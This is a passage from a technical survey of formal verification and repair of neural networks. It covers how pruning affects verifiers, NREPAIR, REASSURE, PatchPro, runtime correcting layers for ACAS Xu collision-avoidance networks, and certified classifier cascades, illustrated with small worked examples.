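| −1 | −4 | −4 | 2 | M and C |
| −2.7 | 4.9 | −0.6 | 7.5 | C |
| −3.5 | 18.5 | 1 | 19.5 | none |
| −5 | 42 | 2 | 42 | none |

All three versions fail below −3, so none of them can make up for the others' failures there. C's violation set lies inside M's, which lies inside D's, so a rule that returns one of the three outputs can do no better than C alone.

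The difference between the two examples comes from the signs of the output weights. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so in a network with one hidden layer, deleting a neuron with a positive output weight can never raise the output, and deleting one with a negative output weight can never lower it. Both of N's output weights are positive, so either deletion helps keep the output under a limit, each on a different half of the interval. M's first neuron has an output weight of −1 and is the only thing that keeps M's output down. In deeper networks, a neuron can raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others, so deleting one may remove some violations and create others.

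Weight pruning allows more ways to change M. Removing the weight of 2 from the first neuron makes it output 8 for every input, and M then fails only for inputs below about −2.73. Deleting the second neuron as well leaves a network that complies only because it outputs −6 for every input.

Pruning usually removes the smallest weight, but this can have opposite effects on the same function, depending on how its weights are scaled. M's four weights are 2, −3, −1 and 5. The smallest in size is −1, and removing it disconnects the first neuron, which gives D, the worst of the three versions. But −ReLU(8 + 2x) equals −2 ReLU(4 + x), so M can also be written with the weights 1, −3, −2 and 5. The smallest is now 1, the first neuron's input weight, and removing it shrinks the violation set to the inputs below −2.73. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters for a specification.

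### Proofs that become easier

Researchers began pruning networks to help verifiers soon after the first verifiers appeared. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that setting small weights to zero slightly raised a network's test error, but it lowered the proven upper limit on the network's error under attack because the solver ran out of time on fewer images. According to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), exact verification of even small MNIST networks was almost intractable without pruning and a training penalty on large weights.

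*Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of pruning using three verifiers. Each problem concerned local robustness within a radius of 0.1 around one image and had a ten-minute limit. The table shows the results for the smaller of the paper's two MNIST networks under the heaviest pruning. The robustness scores come from a simple attack, not a verifier.

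| Version | Hidden neurons | Weights | Solved by Marabou (of 19) | Solved by MIPVerify (of 20) | Solved by ERAN (of 20) | Accuracy | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 32.2% |
| Weight pruning | 112 | 5,290 | 8 | 5 | 14 | 98.2% | 34.6% |
| Neuron pruning | 27 | 9,624 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 95.1% | 17.0% |

Neuron pruning helped the verifiers more than weight pruning did, even though it left more weights in place. This is probably because a complete verifier may have to split on each ReLU neuron, and weight pruning leaves most of the neurons. An incomplete version of ERAN, which does no splitting, was faster on the weight-pruned network, taking 0.23 seconds per problem, compared with 0.40 after neuron pruning and 2.12 for the original.

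The version that was easiest to verify was also the least robust to the attack. Both can be true because a verification problem counts as solved whether it ends in a proof or a counterexample. Guidotti and colleagues included images on which the attack had already succeeded against every version, and for those the correct answer was always a counterexample. Robustness followed a different pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, where weight pruning generally lowered it. They could not explain the discrepancy.

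On some of the sparsest pruned networks, Marabou immediately reported that no counterexample existed, and MIPVerify returned invalid numbers. Guidotti and colleagues counted these cases as timeouts. They suspected numerical instability, and MIPVerify's developers confirmed it for their tool. An unjustified report that no counterexample exists amounts to a false proof, so pruning a network to help a verifier can make the verifier less reliable.

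A classifier's true robust accuracy usually cannot be measured, but it lies between two figures that can. Certified robust accuracy is a lower limit, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might succeed on more images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) report both for CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* For one classifier trained to resist attacks, the limits were 1.5 and 68.6 per cent before pruning, and 23.5 and 55.4 per cent with 3 per cent of the weights left in the pruned layers. Because the lower limit rose and the upper limit fell, true robust accuracy may have risen or fallen. Ordinary accuracy dropped from 82.4 to 62.2 per cent.

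Li and colleagues attribute the additional proofs largely to neuron stability. A neuron is stable on a region if it is either active for every input there or inactive for every input, and a verifier does not need to split on stable neurons. Pruning reduced the share of unstable neurons. But a network whose neurons are all stable on a region computes a linear function there, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

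The results were better for a classifier that had undergone certified training, which minimises a loss based on the kind of bounds a verifier computes. With 13 per cent of the weights left, certified accuracy rose from 43.0 to 50.1 per cent and ordinary accuracy from 54.1 to 61.0. This gain is harder to credit to pruning itself because Li and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrained the network after each round of pruning, and because they verified the networks from all the rounds on 200 images and reported the best result.

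Pruning a certified network after training can instead lower its certified accuracy. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) removed 70 per cent of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its certified accuracy fell from 62.8 per cent to 57.3 or 54.9, depending on the pruning method. Their method, CACTUS, includes pruned copies of the network in the training loss, so the weights are trained to work both with and without pruning. The network trained this way had a certified accuracy of 61.9 per cent before pruning and 64.7 or 61.6 afterwards. The contrast with Li and colleagues' results suggests that retraining, or training with pruning in mind, accounts for much of the benefit.

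Another option is to limit what pruning may change. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, make each layer as sparse as a linear program allows. The network must still classify every image in a validation set correctly, and each neuron must stay active or inactive on those images as before. On MNIST, a verifier could prove robustness for up to 76 times as many test images as with the original network, and up to 46 times as many as after ordinary magnitude pruning. The constraints guarantee the right class only on the validation images, so the developer still needs the verifier to check the regions around them.

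### Removals that a verifier has checked

A verifier can also identify neurons that are safe to remove. Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2020), in *Simplifying Neural Networks Using Formal Verification*, looked for neurons in the 45 ACAS Xu networks that output zero for every input. They ran each network on 20,000 random inputs, which ruled out about 93 per cent of the hidden neurons, then used a verifier to check the remaining 1,069. It proved 535 removable, found counterexamples for 15 and timed out on 519. The 535 were 4 per cent of all the hidden neurons, and no network lost more than 29 of its 300.

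If a neuron always outputs zero, removing it leaves the network's function unchanged. Its violation set is then exactly the same as before, so this kind of pruning can neither harm compliance nor repair a violation. (The proofs are slightly weaker than this. The verifier could not express "not equal to zero", so Gokulanathan and colleagues asked whether the neuron could reach 0.01.)

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, extended the method to neurons that are always active. Such a neuron computes a linear function, which the next layer can absorb. Over the whole input space, this raised the share of removable neurons only to 4.2 per cent. Lahav and Katz then divided the input space into 32,768 boxes and simplified a separate copy of the network for each. In a sample of 50 boxes, they could remove an average of 82.5 per cent of the neurons.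 Most of these removals leave the scores unchanged, but some preserve only the winning advisory. Those removals could still change which advisory ranks last, and so make the network violate property 2.

Slicing produces a family of small pruned networks, each covering part of the input space. If every removal is exact, the family reproduces the original function, including its violations. In the running example, N's first neuron is always zero on [−1, 0] and its second is always zero on [0, 1]. Exact slicing therefore assigns A to the negative half and B to the positive half, and each fails on the half it is assigned.

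Lahav and Katz also allow removals that change the output by a limited amount. Their most permissive setting raised the share of removable neurons to 4.9 per cent, but the computed limit on the output error grew to 525, though they note that their limits are far from tight. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) derives a formula that limits how much pruning can change the control signals of networks that steer robots and other machines.

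If pruning moves N's output by at most d anywhere on the interval, inputs where N complied by a margin of more than d still comply, and inputs where it failed by more than d still fail. N exceeds its limit by 1.2 at both ends of the interval, so any pruning with d below 1.2 leaves both ends in the violation set. However many copies a developer makes this way, all of them will fail at both ends, so no copy can make up for another's failure there.

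A developer can also prune a copy of a network, use the copy for the proof, and deploy the original. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) uses pruned copies as stand-ins on 160 verification problems. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that a robustness proof for the pruned copy also holds for the original if the correct class's score leads by more than twice the largest difference between the two networks' scores.

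### The theorem that pruning cannot worsen a robustness bound

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, October 2025) proved a general result about pruning in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The trained network is called a policy, and an attacker may shift each observation it receives by up to ε. The robustness gap is the expected reward that the policy loses under the worst such attack.

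The theorem limits this gap to a constant times ε times L. For a ReLU network, L is the product over all layers of

min( ‖W‖_F , √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞) ),

where W is the layer's weight matrix. ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖_∞ are the largest column sum and the largest row sum of the weights' absolute values. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these numbers, so it cannot increase L.

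This proves that the bound cannot get worse. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust", which doesn't follow. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x + 2) for x in [−1, 1], with output weights of 1 and −1. The two cancel out, so the output is always 0 and an attacker cannot change it by shifting x. Pruning the second neuron halves L, from 2 to 1, but the output becomes x + 2, which the attacker can change.

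A further problem for an input-output specification is that L limits how fast the output can change but doesn't determine which values the output takes. L is about 18.4 for M, 2 for C and 15 for D. D therefore has a better bound than M, yet M complies on every input from −2.41 to 0 and D complies on none.

Local robustness is closer to what L measures, but even there pruning can improve the bound and lose a certificate. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 at some image and the bound allows this lead to change by at most 0.8 within the radius, so the image is certified. If pruning lowers the permitted change to 0.5 but also cuts the lead to 0.3, the image is no longer certified, even though the bound has improved. In the extreme case, removing every weight makes L zero. Shifting the observations then has no effect, but the policy is useless because it responds identically to all of them.

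Pedley and colleagues account for some of this. Their second theorem adds a term for the reward lost through pruning, and they note that the bound can be loose and that further training can raise L again. They also tested pruning during training on simulated robots, measuring the reward earned under four kinds of attack. Robustness improved for hopper, a one-legged robot, until about 40 per cent of the weights were gone. For walker2d, a two-legged robot, it rose at first but collapsed when more than 50 per cent were removed. These results cover only particular attacks, so they don't certify either robot, but they show that heavy pruning can do serious harm.

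### Rechecking a pruned policy by model checking

A safer approach is to prune the network and then verify the result directly. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) does this with a tool called VERINTER. Its specifications, such as "the probability of a collision is at most 1 per cent", concern whole sequences of decisions. Like relational specifications, they have no violation set, because no single decision has to break the requirement by itself.

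VERINTER needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the policy for its action, adds the states that can follow, and continues until it has added every state the policy can reach. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of the event being checked. After pruning, VERINTER repeats the process, since the pruned policy may choose other actions and reach other states.

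In one experiment, Gross and Spieker disconnected a single input to the policy in each of five small environments. A simulated taxi still completed two jobs with certainty when its policy no longer received the passenger's horizontal position. In the game Freeway, the probability of crossing the road fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. But in Avoidance, where the policy must avoid collisions, the probability of success fell from 0.68 to 0.25. Such a drop would be hard to predict from the number of weights removed.

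Gross and Spieker also report that pruning about 42 per cent of the taxi policy's first layer slightly raised its chance of completing two jobs, and suggest that pruning could improve safety. But the original taxi policy already completed two jobs with certainty, so unless this experiment used a different policy, the increase must be relative to a less pruned version.

The probabilities are exact for the model and apply to the pruned policy itself. But the developer needs an accurate model with few enough states to enumerate, which limits the method to fairly simple environments.

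### Ensembles of pruned and retrained networks

Pruning also reduces the computing resources an ensemble needs, and researchers have mostly used it for this purpose. In *Learning Sparse Structured Ensembles with SG-MCMC and Network Pruning*, Zhang and Ou (2018) add random noise while training a network and save copies during training. They then prune and retrain each copy and average the predictions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. An ensemble of four language models made this way had a perplexity of 68.6, compared with 78.4 for a single large model, and used 40 per cent as many parameters in total.

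Later methods start from one fully trained parent network. *Prune and Tune Ensembles* (2022) prunes several copies of the parent in different ways, retrains each briefly, and reports accuracy comparable to ensembles trained on four to five times as much data. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) applies a similar idea to pretrained language models such as BERT. The aim is to make the members varied as well as accurate, because, as *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) points out, members that share most of their parameters tend to end up with similar solutions.

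Pruning two copies in opposite patterns, so that one keeps what the other loses, can increase the variety. *Prune and Tune Ensembles* calls this anti-random pruning, and *Stochastic Subnetwork Annealing* (2024) uses mirrored probabilities to similar effect. A and B are opposite copies of N, and C and D are opposite copies of M. A and B cover each other, but C and D both fail below −3. Opposite pruning therefore doesn't guarantee coverage, even in networks with two hidden neurons, and retraining could change the violation sets again.

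*Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks* (2022) comes closer to testing for shared violations. It measures how often an attack designed for one of 40 pruned networks also fools another. If an attack fools only one of two networks, they differ on that input, but only a verifier could rule out a shared violation on other inputs.

No published experiment seems to test an ensemble of pruned networks against a formal specification. It is therefore unknown whether pruning a realistic network in different ways tends to produce networks that violate the specification on different inputs, as with A and B, or networks that share some violations, as with C and D. The ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2 would be convenient for testing this.

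## Routing each input to a network verified for its region

The pruned networks A and B from the running example cover each other, but the developer still needs a way to choose between them for a given input. To make that choice in advance, the developer divides X into regions and proves, for each region, that one of the networks complies there. The running system then only has to find the region that contains the input and run the network chosen for it.

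### The guarantee and its proof

Let the members be N₁, ..., N_k, and suppose a verifier has proved that each N_i complies on every input in a region R_i. Suppose also that the regions together contain all of X, and that a router r picks, for each x in X, a member whose region contains x. The system outputs

F(x) = N_r(x) (x).

Then F satisfies the input-output specification (X, Y). To prove this, take any x in X and let j = r(x). By the choice of j, x lies in R_j. N_j complies everywhere in R_j, so F(x) = N_j(x) lies in Y.

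The proof doesn't depend on how a member behaves outside its own region, so every member may violate the specification somewhere. The proof's conditions imply coverage, because every input lies in a region where some member complies. Routing also requires the developer to know where each member complies, in a form that a program can check quickly.

In the running example, N complies from −0.4 to 0.4, A complies from −0.4 upwards, and B complies up to 0.4. A router can therefore use N in the middle, A on the right and B on the left. The resulting system outputs 2|x| in the middle and zero elsewhere, so its output never exceeds 0.8 and matches N's wherever N complies.

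The drawback is that the output jumps from 0.8 at x = 0.4 to zero just above it. Suppose a relational specification also required the outputs at any two inputs within 0.01 of each other to differ by at most 0.05. N, A and B would each satisfy it, because none of their outputs changes by more than 0.02 over that distance. The routed system would violate it at both boundaries. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only requirements on individual inputs, not ones that compare two.

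Where regions overlap, the developer can choose where to switch networks. N and A both comply from −0.4 to 0.4, so the boundary between them can lie anywhere in that range. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.3 shrinks the jump to 0.6, but the system then no longer uses N's acceptable outputs between 0.3 and 0.4. A small move, say to 0.39, is worth making in any case, because rounding could otherwise send an input just above 0.4 to N.

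Routing is also cheap at run time. Only one network runs for each input, however many members there are.

### NREPAIR

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes NREPAIR, a tool that builds a routed system from one faulty network.

1. Try to verify the network on the whole of X with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that is sound but incomplete. If the proof succeeds, keep the network as it is.
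2. If the proof fails, cut X in half and repeat the process on each half.
3. When a failing region can't be split further, find a counterexample in it and modify a few neurons in a copy of the network, until DeepPoly proves that the copy complies on that region.
4. Add gates that send each input to the copy made for its region. Inputs outside X go to the original network.

In step 3, NREPAIR computes how strongly each neuron's output affects the violation at the counterexample. It picks the neuron with the largest effect and replaces its output with a constant, shifted slightly in the direction that reduces the violation. If that isn't enough, it shifts the same neuron again or moves on to another. It may change at most 5 per cent of the neurons.

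In the running example, x = 0.7 is a counterexample in the region from 0.5 to 1. The first neuron outputs 0.7 there and has an output weight of 2. If the repair aims to reduce the network's output and uses a step size of 0.1, the first step sets the neuron's output to a constant 0.5 and the second to a constant 0.3. The copy then outputs 0.6 throughout the region, so it complies. The change can do damage outside the region. At x = −0.3, the copy outputs 1.2, where N's output of 0.6 was allowed. The gate makes such a crude change acceptable by sending the copy only inputs from its own region.

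Dong and colleagues tested NREPAIR on 36 ACAS Xu tasks, 34 for property 2 and the other two for properties 7 and 8. Each task had 2 to 22 regions that needed repair. On average, NREPAIR repaired 98.46 per cent of a task's regions and changed about 3 of the network's 300 neurons per region. It repaired every region in 32 tasks and left six regions unrepaired across the other four. A successful repair took about six minutes, nearly all of it spent on verification.

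SpecRepair, which retrains the whole network, failed on properties 7 and 8. NREPAIR fully repaired the network for property 8 and fixed nine of the eleven regions for property 7. The two tools use different verifiers, so the comparison is loose, but the results fit the idea that a repair is easier to find when it only has to work in a small region.

The repaired systems gave the same advice as the originals on 97.51 per cent of test inputs. Dong and colleagues drew these inputs from the property's input set and kept only those on which the original network satisfied the property. The repaired systems always agree with the originals outside that set, because the gate runs the original network there.

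To measure how much the gate matters, they also tested repaired networks without it. In each of 551 tasks on image classifiers, they repaired a copy of the network to be locally robust (in the labelled form) around one image, then used that copy on the entire test set. The table shows the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the original network's.

| Hidden layers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
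| 3 | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 75.4% |
| 7 | 65.5% | 60.4% |

In the deepest networks, changing about a dozen neurons in a way that was provably correct around one image reduced accuracy elsewhere by more than a third. Dong and colleagues stress that the changed copies were never meant to be used on other inputs. The results are a good argument for routing, because a gate confines this damage.

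But routing's guarantee is less useful for the image tasks than for ACAS Xu. In the image tasks, the gate recognises an input by its distance from an image whose label the developer already knows, so within that distance the system could return the label without running any network. The ACAS Xu specification rules out some advice but leaves the network to choose among the rest.

### Regions where no member complies

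Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls in a region that NREPAIR can't repair. This works if someone can respond. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), Leino, Fromherz and colleagues argue that this approach is not acceptable for a system like ACAS Xu, because an unmanned aircraft can't abort the computation in mid-flight.

The router can instead send these inputs to something other than a neural network, such as a shield. In reinforcement learning, a shield checks each action a policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) tested an always-active shield on a simple navigation task. The shield prevented every collision but slowed the policy by a factor of 31 to 40, even though it overrode only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

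Their method restricts the shield to the regions where it may be needed. It uses random sampling to find regions where the policy looks safe, then checks each one with Marabou, a complete verifier. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the method returns the region to the unsafe list. At run time, the shield is active only outside the confirmed regions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) adopts the same scheme for robots. For the routing guarantee, the shielded policy counts as a member that complies on all of X, and the router uses it sparingly because it is slow.

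A second network could replace the shield if it met the specification wherever the first one violates it. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on each of two tasks, varying only the random starting weights. The five best policies on the navigation task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five, and none of the hundreds of policies analysed was safe on the whole input domain. These results don't show whether any policy is safe where another fails, which would require comparing the sets of inputs on which they violate the specification.

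### REASSURE and PatchPro

A gate that switches between networks can make the output jump, as in the running example. REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), avoids this by keeping the original network and adding a patch that fades out at the edges of the faulty region. It builds one patch for each faulty linear region, which is a region where the network computes a single linear function and violates the specification somewhere.

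Each patch has two parts. The correction p(x) is a linear function (plus a constant) that brings the output into Y on the whole region. A linear program finds the one whose largest value on the region is as small as possible. The support function g(x) equals 1 on the region and falls to zero over a short distance outside it. A parameter γ sets how short, with a larger γ giving a steeper fall. The patch combines the two:

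h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K g(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as p ever gets on X, in either direction. Inside the region g is 1, so K cancels and h equals p. Where g is zero, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so h is zero. The repaired network is the original plus h, which is still an ordinary ReLU network.

In the running example, [0, 1] is a faulty linear region because 2x exceeds 0.8 on part of it. The output at x = 1 must fall by at least 1.2, and p(x) = −1.2x is one of several corrections that never exceed this amount. The patched output is 0.8x, the same as after retraining with SpecRepair's penalty. It complies but again lowers outputs that were already acceptable. REASSURE's changes are local to a linear region, which can be much larger than the part that fails.

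Where two faulty regions share a boundary, both patches would correct the output there, so it would be corrected twice. Fu and Li therefore apply the first correction to both regions, then add the difference between the two corrections on the second region only. The repaired output is continuous, but it can change sharply. If a correction of 0.8 fades out over a distance of 0.01, the repaired output can change 40 times as fast there as N's output, so the repaired network would still violate the relational requirement from earlier.

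Fu and Li prove that REASSURE always finds a patch and that the patched network satisfies the specification. They also prove that the patch doesn't affect linear regions that don't border the faulty one, and that bordering regions that complied before still comply. These results rest on some conditions:

- The developer has to identify every faulty linear region.
- γ has to be large enough, and Fu and Li leave finding a lower limit for it to future work.
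- Y has to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed outputs is also allowed. Property 2 of ACAS Xu isn't of this kind, because it requires at least one of four scores to exceed the score for "clear of conflict". A developer could choose one of the four in advance, which makes the requirement stricter.

In one test, Fu and Li repaired a small HorizontalCAS network with 87 faulty linear regions. REASSURE patched them all in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 per cent. With PRDNN, which changes the weights of one layer, accuracy fell to 85.6 per cent. But REASSURE's patches added an average of 66 parameters each, so together they were nearly twice the size of the original network, which had about 3,000 parameters.

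The patches may do little for other inputs. When Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified images from the MNIST test set, accuracy on that set rose from 98.0 to 99.0 per cent. The set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the entire gain.

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same weakness when they compared REASSURE with their own tool, PatchPro. On a small MNIST network with a robustness radius of 0.1, REASSURE fixed every counterexample it was given, but at most 2.4 per cent of other counterexamples from the same boxes around the images. Such a box can contain many linear regions, and a patch covers only the one containing the given counterexample.

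PatchPro trains one patch for each box and adds its output to the original network's. DeepPoly computes an upper bound on the violation over the whole box, and training reduces this bound. Once it reaches zero, the box is certified. If training stalls, PatchPro splits the box, as NREPAIR does, but keeps a single patch for all the pieces. At run time, an indicator checks which boxes contain the input and switches on their patches. (If two boxes overlap, both patches act at once, and a proof about each patch by itself doesn't cover their sum.)

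Chi and colleagues' PatchPro repaired violations of property 2 in 35 ACAS Xu networks this way, with one patch per network. The repair took 21 seconds on average and changed none of the advice on their test inputs. REASSURE took 541 seconds and changed the advice on 85 per cent of those inputs. The 85 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with REASSURE's locality theorem, unless most of the test inputs lay in patched regions or the patches faded too slowly outside them. Each PatchPro patch is as large as the original network, so the repaired system needs about twice the memory.

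PatchPro also certified up to 1,000 boxes around MNIST images, with no loss of accuracy. For images outside these boxes, it offers no proof and switches on the patches for images of the class that the original network predicts. Chi and colleagues report that this withstood attacks on about 96 per cent of test images, even at a radius of 0.3, but their procedure chooses the patches from the clean image before the attack begins. A deployed classifier would receive only the attacked image, which the original network may misclassify. Chi and colleagues propose detecting such images by sampling, which succeeds with high probability but not certainty.

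### Experts for classes instead of regions

A router can also divide the work by class. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) makes one modified copy of a classifier, called an expert, for each class. A constraint solver changes a few weights in one layer so that the expert handles a chosen set of examples correctly. For repairs to the last layer, the set contains five misclassified and five correctly classified images, plus up to 100 ordinary images if the aim is to resist attacks.

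Every input goes to all the experts, but an expert's prediction counts only if it is that expert's own class. If only one expert predicts its own class, the system returns that class, and if none does, it returns the original network's answer. If several do, the system can use the original network's answer, use the most confident expert's answer, or have the other experts vote. Usman and colleagues also tried merging all the changes into a single network.

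NNrepair raised ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. It helped more with a backdoor in an MNIST network, where accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 10.4 to 55.9 per cent and accuracy on normal images fell by 3.1 points. On MNIST images altered by an attack, accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.8 per cent. These are the best results from several ways of combining the experts, chosen by test score, so they probably make the method look slightly better than it is.

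The proof is much weaker than NREPAIR's. A last-layer repair guarantees the right class only for the images given to the solver. A repair to an earlier layer guarantees only a pattern of active neurons that usually goes with the right class. Combining the experts can break even these guarantees, because a second expert may claim an image that the first one handles correctly.

Adding a verifier would not easily close the gap. The region assigned to the expert for class 7 is the set of images that this expert labels 7. A certificate for that region would have to prove that every image in it shows a 7, but no specification defines which images show a 7.

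### Checking the output while the system runs

If a program can check whether an output lies in Y, as it can for property 2, the router can return the first output that passes and doesn't need regions. The developer still has to prove coverage, but doesn't need to know where each member complies. The system may have to run several networks before it can answer.

The same check can also trigger a correction. Leino and colleagues add a final layer to a single network that tests each output and reorders the scores if they violate the specification. Their method handles requirements about the order of the scores, which include nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties but not the tenth, which sets a numerical limit on one score.

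The layer first finds the properties that apply to the input. It then looks for an order of the scores that satisfies all of them. Such an order exists as long as the requirements, such as "score 0 above score 2", contain no cycle, which a program can check on a graph. Finally, the layer assigns the network's original scores to the outputs in the new order.

Leino and colleagues give an example for property 2. They treat the highest score as the best, so "clear of conflict", listed first, must not have the lowest score. The network outputs (100, 900, 300, 140, 500), which violates the property. The corrected output is (300, 900, 140, 100, 500). The second advisory still has the highest score, so the advice doesn't change.

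They prove that if any permitted order keeps the network's top choice in first place, the correction also keeps it there. The corrected network is therefore at least as accurate as the original whenever the specification permits the right answer on every input. The layer returns no answer for an input if and only if no order satisfies all the requirements at that input.

The method made all 36 non-compliant ACAS Xu networks comply without changing the advice on any test input. ART, which trains a network against bounds computed by a verifier, also produced 36 compliant networks, but their agreement with the originals fell to 94.4 per cent. The first method added 0.26 milliseconds per input. On ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, it added 0.82 milliseconds, because the added time depends on the number of outputs and the requirements, not on the size of the network.

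A correcting layer reduces the need for an ensemble, because a single network with this layer complies on every input where compliance is possible. It doesn't require other networks verified for each region, or even a verifier. For example, capping N's output at 0.8 gives the ideal repair, whereas switching to A gives zero.

An ensemble can still help in two situations. One is when checking whether an output complies is easy but finding a compliant output is hard. Leino and colleagues restrict their method to ordering requirements because correcting an output under other requirements may mean solving an arbitrarily difficult problem at run time. An ensemble only has to check the few outputs its members produce.

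The other case where a second network might help is when the correction has to change the decision itself. Property 8 permits only "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn. If the network recommends a strong right turn, the layer has to promote one of the permitted advisories, using scores from the same network that ranked a forbidden one first. A second network that complies at this input might choose better, because it learned to rank a permitted advisory first. We can't tell from the tests by Leino and colleagues whether it would, because none of their test inputs led to a violation of this kind.

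Neither approach works when the system can't check membership of Y, as with labelled local robustness. Leino and colleagues enforced 500 robustness requirements on a network that predicts vehicle collisions, but each requirement covered only the area around a fixed input whose required answer was known in advance.

### How many regions are needed

Routing by region therefore matters most when the system can't check or correct an output cheaply. Its cost depends on how many regions it takes to cover X. Suppose that at every input at least one member complies by a margin of m or more, as measured by a satisfaction function, and that no member's margin changes by more than L per unit of distance. Then a member that complies by m at the centre of a cube also complies everywhere within a distance m/L of the centre. If X is the interval [−1, 1] in each of d dimensions, it takes at most about

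(L/m)^d

such cubes to fill it, with L/m rounded up to a whole number.

For A and B, m is 0.8 and L is 2, so L/m rounds up to 3 and three regions are enough, although two regions split at zero would also work. The same ratio gives 243 regions in five dimensions, the number of inputs to an ACAS Xu network. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the number of regions has 375 digits.

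This is an upper limit, and splitting only where a proof fails can produce far fewer regions. NREPAIR had at most 22 regions to repair in any of its aircraft tasks. In the worst case, though, finding exactly the regions where a network is safe is hard for any method. Corsi and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

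The limit also shows why the margin matters. Suppose one network fails everywhere above 0.4, another fails everywhere below it, and both comply at 0.4. At least one network then complies at every input, but any interval with 0.4 in its interior contains violations by both. Repeatedly halving [−1, 1] never places a cut exactly at 0.4, so the halving would never end.

Having several members can reduce the number of regions. If NREPAIR's halving procedure stops at intervals of length 1/8, N alone requires 14 regions on [−1, 1] and fails on ten of them. If the developer also has A and B, the first cut is enough, with B on the left half and A on the right. But that system outputs zero everywhere, so the developer may prefer to keep splitting and use N where it complies.

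A developer can also stop before the regions cover X and send the remaining inputs to a fallback. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes a suitable tool, PREMAP2, which computes a growing set of inputs on which a network provably complies. The set is valid whenever the computation stops. One test used images of a stop sign with a bright patch, as if from a sunbeam. Progress was slow at first because the bounds were too loose to certify anything, and it slowed again later as the pieces became smaller.

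Routing can sometimes handle high-dimensional inputs if the regions are defined in a network's feature space, as ProRepair's boxes are, because there are usually far fewer features than input dimensions. Each region R_i is then the set of inputs whose features fall in a given box. The routing guarantee still applies as long as a verifier has checked the final layers for every feature value in that box.

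REASSURE can build its patches in feature space and its proof still holds, but each patch then affects every image with similar features, even if the pixels differ greatly. Fu and Li used this method to correct the classification of 50 images by a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, and accuracy fell from 83.1 to 81.3 per cent. PatchPro also works in feature space on large networks, but it loses the proof because it estimates each box from sampled attacks. The developer still has to list the regions before the system runs. Computing a robustness certificate for each input as it arrives would remove the need for that list.

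## Selecting a member by its own certificate

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) use a cascade, an ensemble that tries its members in a fixed order on each input as it arrives. Each member classifies the input, and a fast, incomplete verifier tries to prove that the member's prediction stays the same within a distance ε of the input. The cascade returns the first prediction for which the proof succeeds and reports that member's certificate as its own. If every proof fails, the cascade returns "no certificate".

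Wong and colleagues designed the cascade to fix a side effect of certified training, which penalises large weights so heavily that many end up at exactly zero and part of the network goes unused. They trained the first member on the whole training set, removed the examples it could certify, trained the next member on the rest, and so on. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255 (two steps on the usual 255-step colour scale), they reported that a cascade raised certified robust accuracy from 53.9 to 63.6 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell from 68.3 to 64.1 per cent.

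### How two sound members can form an unsound cascade

The cascade selects a member separately for each input, so it may use the member with the certificate at x for x itself and a different member for the neighbours of x. Switching members can violate the relational form of local robustness, as with the earlier pair of road-sign classifiers. This can happen even though the cascade appears to benefit from coverage, since only one member needs a certificate at each input.

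Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade can certify an input at which it is not locally robust, even if the verifier is sound for every member. Their counterexample needs only two members and two inputs, x and x′, at most ε apart.

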